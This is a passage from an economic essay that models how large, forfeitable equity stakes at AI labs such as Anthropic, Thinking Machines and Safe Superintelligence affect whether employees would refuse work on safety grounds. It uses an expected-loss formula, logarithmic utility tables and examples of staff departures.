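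Matching adds to the effect. If Anthropic matched the pledged shares one for one, the same 10% fall would cost charities $1 million, so the employee and the charities together would lose $1.5 million instead of $1 million.

The donor's beliefs about AI also matter. An effective altruist who agrees with Hubinger's estimate would have to weigh those 100 lives against a risk to everyone alive, and could easily decide that refusing does more good. Motivated reasoning may push the other way, since an estimate of extinction risk is easier to doubt than the money in their account. Generous employees may even be more vulnerable to this than greedy ones, because they can keep quiet for the sake of a charity without feeling bought.

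The timing of a gift also matters. ABC News reports that the lock-up also prevents many employees from giving away most of their shares until the spring. Until then, an employee who was dismissed would lose any unvested shares they had planned to donate, and the charity would not receive them. After the charity has received and sold the shares, a fall in their price can't reduce the gift, so the donor has one less reason to protect the company. Pledges can also go unfulfilled. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe."

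Giving also uses up the money that would have made an employee financially independent. A founder with $20 billion who donates 80% still has $4 billion. An employee who has $5 million after tax and donates 80% would have $1 million left, enough for about $40,000 a year under the 4% rule. That employee would have far less money at stake in the company, but would probably still need the job.

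## What changes if fewer employees hold the equity

Anthropic's employees hold equity worth about $232 billion, or $43.8 million each if 5,300 people shared it evenly. If 530 people shared the same equity evenly, each would have $438 million. Having ten times as much to lose may make employees more reluctant to refuse, but not necessarily ten times more reluctant. A lab can also shrink without concentrating its equity in fewer hands.

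### Layoffs

Suppose Anthropic had dismissed nine in ten of its employees just after listing, regardless of the size of their stakes. Those who left would have kept their vested options, worth up to $133 billion, and forfeited about $77 billion of RSUs. Companies normally cancel forfeited units or save them for later grants rather than share them among the remaining staff. If Anthropic had cancelled them and its total value had stayed the same, each remaining share would have been worth slightly more, and the average stake of the 530 employees who stayed would have risen from $44 million to about $46 million.

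Anthropic would have had to grant the 530 people another $208 billion of equity to raise that average to $438 million. That is about 14% of the company's value, and it would have come at the other shareholders' expense. Without new grants, the share price would have had to rise more than ninefold, making Anthropic worth over $14 trillion. That is nearly three times the $5.12 trillion that Fore gives for Apple, the most valuable company at the time.

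Meta has combined layoffs with very large pay packages. In October 2025 it cut about 600 jobs in AI research and infrastructure. That month Andrew Tulloch, a cofounder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, joined Meta on a package reportedly worth $1.5 billion over six years, according to The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026). Meta then planned 8,000 more layoffs from May 2026 to free money for AI. Employees who survive a layoff may see little of the savings, since Tulloch's package went to a new recruit and Meta also expected to spend at least $115 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026.

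Tulloch did not stay at Meta for long despite his package. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he was going in September 2026 and had delayed his departure until Meta launched Muse, its new family of models. If the reported figure was right and Meta was paying it in equal yearly amounts, he gave up more than $1 billion by leaving.

### Labs that start small

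A few labs have had small staffs and high valuations from the beginning. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, had just over 50 employees in August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). 余 (2026) puts the company's valuation at about $32 billion in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, an article from a Chinese business site.

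Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, had around 140 employees in spring 2026, according to the news aggregator daily.dev. Investors valued it at $12 billion in July 2025. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* that by September 2026 the lab was discussing a new round that would value it at $40 billion or more before the investment. The details came from one of the lab's backers, which had told its own investors about the talks.

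The table divides each company's valuation by its headcount and adds Anthropic for comparison.

| Lab | Valuation | Employees | Company value per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence, summer 2026 | $32 billion | Just over 50 | Up to $640 million |
| Thinking Machines, at its 2025 valuation | $12 billion | About 140 | $86 million |
| Thinking Machines, at the valuation under discussion | $40 billion | About 140 | $286 million |
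| Anthropic, November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | About 5,300 | $283 million |

Thinking Machines has less than 3% as many employees as Anthropic, but at a $40 billion valuation it would be worth almost exactly the same per employee. Investors also expected much less of it, so its small size did not make it more valuable per person.

Company value per employee is larger than the average employee's stake, because investors and founders own most of a lab. Anthropic's staff hold only about 15% of the company. If the staff of Thinking Machines held the same fraction of theirs, their stakes would average $44 million at the higher valuation, the same as at Anthropic. At Safe Superintelligence the average would be nearly $100 million. Neither lab has published the real fraction, and in a company of 50 people a few early researchers could hold most of the staff's equity.

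Much of a small lab's value may also reflect money it has raised to buy computing power. Safe Superintelligence has raised $7 billion, about $5 billion of it from the chipmaker Nvidia. It has no product, and it expects Nvidia's investment to increase its computing power tenfold within a year, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. Investors in private companies usually have the right to get their money back before employees receive anything for their shares. If Safe Superintelligence did poorly and sold itself for $7 billion, its investors could take the whole price and its employees would get nothing, even though the company had once been worth $640 million per employee.

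Both labs have lost people who probably had some of the largest stakes. Daniel Gross, a cofounder of Safe Superintelligence, left for Meta. Five employees left Thinking Machines in a single week in January 2026, four of them for OpenAI, according to The Decoder. By April, The Next Web counted nine departures from the founding team, five to Meta, three to OpenAI and one to xAI. The lab was about a year old in January, so on an ordinary four-year vesting schedule, anyone who left then would have forfeited around three quarters of their first grant.

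Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, explain why that did not keep employees at the startup. Young labs can seldom match the cash that large companies offer, and their stock options are riskier. Google and Meta have let some AI researchers turn equity into cash within months, and employees at OpenAI and Anthropic had the prospect of a public listing. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise".

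A founder's equity in a small lab may one day be worth billions of dollars, but the founder has to discount that sum for the chance that the lab fails and for the years before anyone can sell. The equity may therefore do less to deter the founder from refusing than a smaller stake in an established company would.

### Valuations that outgrow hiring

So far, employees' stakes have grown mainly because valuations have risen faster than headcount. Between early 2024 and March 2026, OpenAI's staff grew from 770 to 4,500 and its valuation rose from $86 billion to $852 billion, which increased company value per employee from $112 million to $189 million. Anthropic's value per employee rose faster. It was about $65 million in March 2025, when investors valued the company at $61.5 billion, based on a headcount of 940 a few months earlier. By the listing, value per employee had more than quadrupled,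 even though the company had over five times as many employees.

This growth goes mostly to people who joined early, when a grant of the same value came with more shares. A researcher who received $8 million of Anthropic stock in March 2025 would have had well over $100 million at the listing, even after the company issued many new shares, compared with $8 million for a researcher who received a grant of the same value at the listing price.

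If a lab stopped hiring and its valuation kept rising, its long-serving employees would hold very valuable equity. But most of that equity would have vested, so they would forfeit a smaller fraction of it by leaving, unless the company made large refresher grants every year.

How much equity a lab would need to offer each remaining employee depends on why its staff had become so small. If AI systems did most of the research and almost anyone could supervise them, the lab could offer much less. If only a few people could direct those systems well, it might have to offer more. Meta's package for Tulloch fits the second case, but he was one of a handful of researchers that several companies were competing to hire.

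With fewer employees, each may therefore have a larger stake, but only if the company's value grows or its leaders give the remaining staff a larger share of it. The rest of this argument assumes that one of these has happened.

### A formula for the cost of refusing

A single formula can combine forfeiture, clawback, restrictions on sales and the share price, which the earlier sections treated separately. The formula was made for illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data.

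| Symbol | Meaning | What a smaller staff might change |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that refusing costs the employee the job | Lower if the employee is hard to replace, higher if AI can do the work |
| *U* | Value of unvested equity | Higher if stakes grow |
| *V* | Value of vested equity | Higher if stakes grow |
| *k* | Fraction of vested equity that a dismissed employee would lose or be unable to sell | Nothing directly, since it depends on contracts and on whether the company has listed |
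| *d* | Fraction by which the refusal lowers the share price | Higher if each employee matters more to the company |

The expected loss from refusing is

*p* × (*U* + *k* × *V*) + *d* × [(1 − *p*) × (*U* + *V*) + *p* × (1 − *k*) × *V*]

The first part is what the employee loses on average through dismissal, which is all of the unvested equity and some fraction of the vested equity. The second part is the fall in value of the equity the employee still has, so the formula does not count any dollar twice. An employee who keeps the job still has the whole stake, while one who is dismissed has only the vested equity that the company has not taken back.

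The fraction *k* covers both outright loss and delay. If the company claws back all vested equity, *k* is 1. If it only keeps a former employee out of share sales, *k* is the fraction of their vested equity whose certain loss would hurt as much as the wait. That was about 0.56 for the family in the earlier tender offer example, or 0.11 if their shares were less risky. For an employee of a listed company whose lock-up has ended, *k* is normally close to zero.

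Consider an Anthropic employee with an average holding, split into $16 million of unvested RSUs and $28 million of options. For simplicity, suppose all the options have vested. The employee thinks that refusing carries a 20% chance of dismissal and would lower the share price by 1%. If the company can't cancel vested equity, the formula gives an expected loss of $3.6 million, with $3.2 million from the risk of dismissal and about $400,000 from the lower share price. If the company could cancel all the vested equity as well, the expected loss would be about $9.2 million.

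The formula can also show a gain from refusing, because *d* is negative if refusal protects the share price. This was the case for the OpenAI employees who demanded Sam Altman's return. Their *p* was also close to zero once several hundred of them had signed the letter.

If fewer employees hold the equity, so that each holding is ten times as large and nothing else changes, the expected dollar loss from refusing is also ten times as large. It is $36 million if the vested equity is safe and $92 million if it is not.

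### How much a tenfold stake adds

Very few people care about money in direct proportion to the amount. Losing $36 million would ruin most people, but someone with $438 million might hardly have to change how they live.

Earlier examples assumed that each halving of wealth hurts equally. Economists call this logarithmic utility, because it measures the value of someone's wealth by its natural logarithm. A loss reduces utility by the logarithm of wealth before it minus the logarithm afterwards. Losing half of everything reduces utility by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, whether the person started with $1 million or $1 billion.

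Suppose an employee has $1 million of other wealth. With a stake of $43.8 million, losing half of it would cut their total wealth from $44.8 million to $22.9 million, a loss of 0.671 in log utility. With a stake of $438 million, their total wealth would fall from $439 million to $220 million, a loss of 0.691. The utility loss is only 3% larger with the larger stake, although the employee loses ten times as many dollars.

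If the employees lost their entire stakes, however, each would be left with $1 million. The loss of utility would be 3.80 for the employee with the smaller stake and 6.08 for the one with the larger, so a stake ten times as large makes the loss 60% greater.

The value of an extra dollar may also fall faster than this as wealth grows. Economists measure how fast it falls with a number called relative risk aversion. At 1, the logarithmic case, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone whose wealth has doubled. At 2, it is worth a quarter as much. The table shows how much each loss matters under both assumptions. Numbers in the same row can be compared, but numbers for different values of risk aversion can't, because they use different scales.

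| Risk aversion and loss | $43.8 million stake | $438 million stake | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, half the stake | 0.671 | 0.691 | 3% more |
| 1, the whole stake | 3.80 | 6.08 | 60% more |
| 2, half the stake | 0.0213 | 0.0023 | 89% less |
| 2, the whole stake | 0.978 | 0.998 | 2% more |

At a risk aversion of 2, losing half of the larger stake hurts an employee only about a ninth as much as losing half of the smaller one. An employee left with $220 million could still buy almost anything, so losing the other $219 million would matter little. On this assumption, larger stakes would make employees more willing to refuse, as long as the company could take only part of what they had.

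Research on ordinary people suggests a value between the two. *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion* (Raj Chetty, 2006) inferred a value of around 1, with 2 as roughly the upper limit, from how people's working hours respond to wages and income. *The Marginal Utility of Income* (Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell, 2008) estimated about 1.26 from happiness surveys. At 1.26, losing half of the $438 million stake would hurt a little over half as much as losing half of the $43.8 million one. Very few of the people studied can have had $40 million, let alone $400 million, so applying these estimates to AI researchers is partly guesswork.

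### The fraction the company can take

The fraction of a stake that the company can take matters more than the size of the stake. With logarithmic utility, the employee with $44 million would lose about 0.45 units of utility if the company took only the $16 million of unvested equity, and 3.80 units, more than eight times as much, if it took the vested equity too. Making the stake ten times as large raises the utility lost by only 60% if the company takes the whole stake, and by about 3% if it takes only the unvested part.

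If a lab wanted its employees to feel free to refuse, it would therefore do more by protecting vested equity than by making smaller grants. It could give up any power to cancel vested shares, let former employees sell on the same terms as current ones, and vest equity faster. OpenAI did some of this in 2024 and 2025, and a stock market listing does part of it automatically.

These results depend on the employee having little wealth outside the company. With $10 million in the bank instead of $1 million, losing half of the smaller stake would lower the employee's utility by 0.52, and losing half of the larger stake would lower it by 0.67, which is 28% more. With $100 million in the bank, the loss of utility would more than triple, from 0.17 to 0.52. A $44 million stake is a modest part of the wealth of someone who is already independent, but a $438 million stake is most of it, so the larger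 stake makes them more dependent on the company.

People whose stakes grow tenfold are likely to sell some of their shares along the way. If their other wealth also grew tenfold, losing any given fraction of the stake would reduce their logarithmic utility by the same amount as before. A larger stake would then make them less willing to refuse only if the company kept them from selling, as a private lab that seldom held tender offers might.

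Founders usually have far more equity than employees, but many leave anyway. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that six of xAI's twelve founders had left by February 2026, although a SpaceX listing that could have made their shares easy to sell was only months away. Founders tend to have vested more of their equity than recent hires, so we would expect these departures if the fraction of their equity at risk mattered more than the amount. This is weak evidence, because founders also have more choice of what to do next, and leaving a company is not the same as refusing its instructions.

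### Employees who plan to donate

Employees who intend to give most of their equity away may value every dollar almost equally. Although a second house is worth less to its owner than the first, a charity can usually do about as much good with a second $10 million as with the first. A stake ten times as large could therefore give these employees almost ten times as much to lose by refusing.

Charities can run out of good uses for money, but whether they do depends on total donations. If Anthropic's employees owned $232 billion between them, they would have the same total to give whether there were 530 of them or 5,300. An even split among 530 people would give each about $438 million, which is less than 0.2% of the total and too little for one donor to use up the best opportunities.

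Concentrated equity could affect colleagues very differently. A researcher who wants a comfortable life would be about as willing to refuse with $438 million at stake as with $44 million, and perhaps more willing. A colleague who has pledged nearly everything to charity would see refusal as putting ten times as much good at risk. Anthropic probably has unusually many such donors.

### What one refusal achieves in a smaller staff

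An employee deciding whether to refuse also has to consider whether it would do any good. Let *a* be the amount by which one person's refusal raises the chance that the lab changes course, and let *B* be how much the employee values that change. The employee will refuse if *a* × *B*, plus the value of a clear conscience, exceeds what the employee would lose by refusing.

An engineer on a staff of 5,300 will seldom change a lab's plans by declining a task. If the staff shrinks to 530, that engineer may be the only person who knows how to run a particular test, so *a* could be higher. But investors would also notice the loss of such a person, so *d* could rise too.

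Suppose for simplicity that both rise tenfold when the staff shrinks to a tenth, and that the stakes also grow tenfold. If one refusal lowered the share price by 0.1% with the larger staff, it would lower the price by 1% with the smaller one. The employee's loss through the share price would rise a hundredfold, from about $44,000 to $4.4 million. The table compares the changes for employees with logarithmic utility and for those who value every dollar equally.

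| What changes | Logarithmic utility | Every dollar counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on the lab's decision | 10 times | 10 times |
| Cost of losing half or all of the stake through dismissal | 1.03 to 1.6 times | 10 times |
| Cost of the fall in the share price | About 10 times | 100 times |

Refusing becomes much more attractive to an employee with logarithmic utility who mainly fears dismissal, because their influence grows far more than the utility they would lose. If they mainly fear a lower share price, their influence and the utility they would lose grow together, and the decision is no harder than before.

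When fewer employees hold the equity, refusal becomes no harder for people who value every dollar equally if the main risk is dismissal, but much harder if the main risk is a lower share price. A shrinking staff would therefore most deter committed donors considering a refusal that investors would notice. Some of these donors may also value avoiding a catastrophe so highly that no plausible stake would dissuade them from refusing.

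It is uncertain how much influence one person gains as a staff shrinks. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018), Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell studied inventors who died young. Eight years after such a death, the inventor's former collaborators were earning about 4% less and had about 15% fewer citation-weighted patents. One person can evidently matter a good deal to a small team, but the study doesn't show how much the company suffers.

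Thinking Machines gives some idea of the effect on investors. It was seeking money at a $50 billion valuation when the five employees left in January 2026. The Decoder reports that investors grew uneasy, and Palazzolo wrote that several had been caught completely off guard. In September the lab was in talks again, at a valuation of $40 billion or more. Even if the departures explained the whole difference, which is unlikely after eight months, each would have lowered the valuation by about 4%. That would be a large effect for one person, and far larger than any single critic seems to have had on OpenAI.

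Стаценко (2026) points out in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* that $40 billion was still more than three times the lab's 2025 valuation. By then, Thinking Machines had lost much of its founding team, and Murati had hired experienced replacements. Most of those who left had gone to competitors, which probably worried investors more than a researcher refusing a task would have.

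The comparison also holds only if nobody else can do the refused work. If a lab has a small staff because AI systems do most of its research, its leaders may give the task to one of those systems. A refusal would then have little effect on the decision or the share price, but the employee would still risk dismissal.

### Rival offers and other things the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out any new grant that another company offers to replace forfeited equity. Luke Metz left Thinking Machines for OpenAI in January 2026 and had moved to Meta by August, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). Someone with offers like that can subtract the new grant from *U*, though a researcher known for refusing work might receive fewer offers. Google DeepMind also holds some departing staff to noncompetes of six to twelve months on full salary, according to The Next Web, so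 a new employer may have to wait.

*U* also leaves out future pay. An employee who expects another $10 million in refresher grants over the next few years loses the chance to earn it, and in a small lab with generous grants that could be worth more than the equity already promised. Including future pay would raise the cost of refusing, especially for recent hires.

The formula also applies to one person at a time. A few hundred people may agree on a joint refusal more easily than several thousand could, which would lower *p* for each of them, but managers of a small staff can also identify a lone objector more easily. The average stake can also mislead. If a handful of people hold most of a small lab's equity, its typical employee may have no more at stake than a typical employee of a large lab.

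People also stay or leave for reasons unrelated to the size of their equity stake. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI in July 2026 after months of severe illness (Ramesh, 2026, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles*). Friendships, interesting work and access to computing power can keep a researcher at a lab as effectively as money does.

Finally, the formula leaves out motivated reasoning. A person with $438 million at stake may find it easier to believe a model is safe than a person with $44 million, even if losing half their stake would hurt both about equally. This bias would lower *B* rather than raise the cost, and no one has yet measured whether it grows with the size of the stake.
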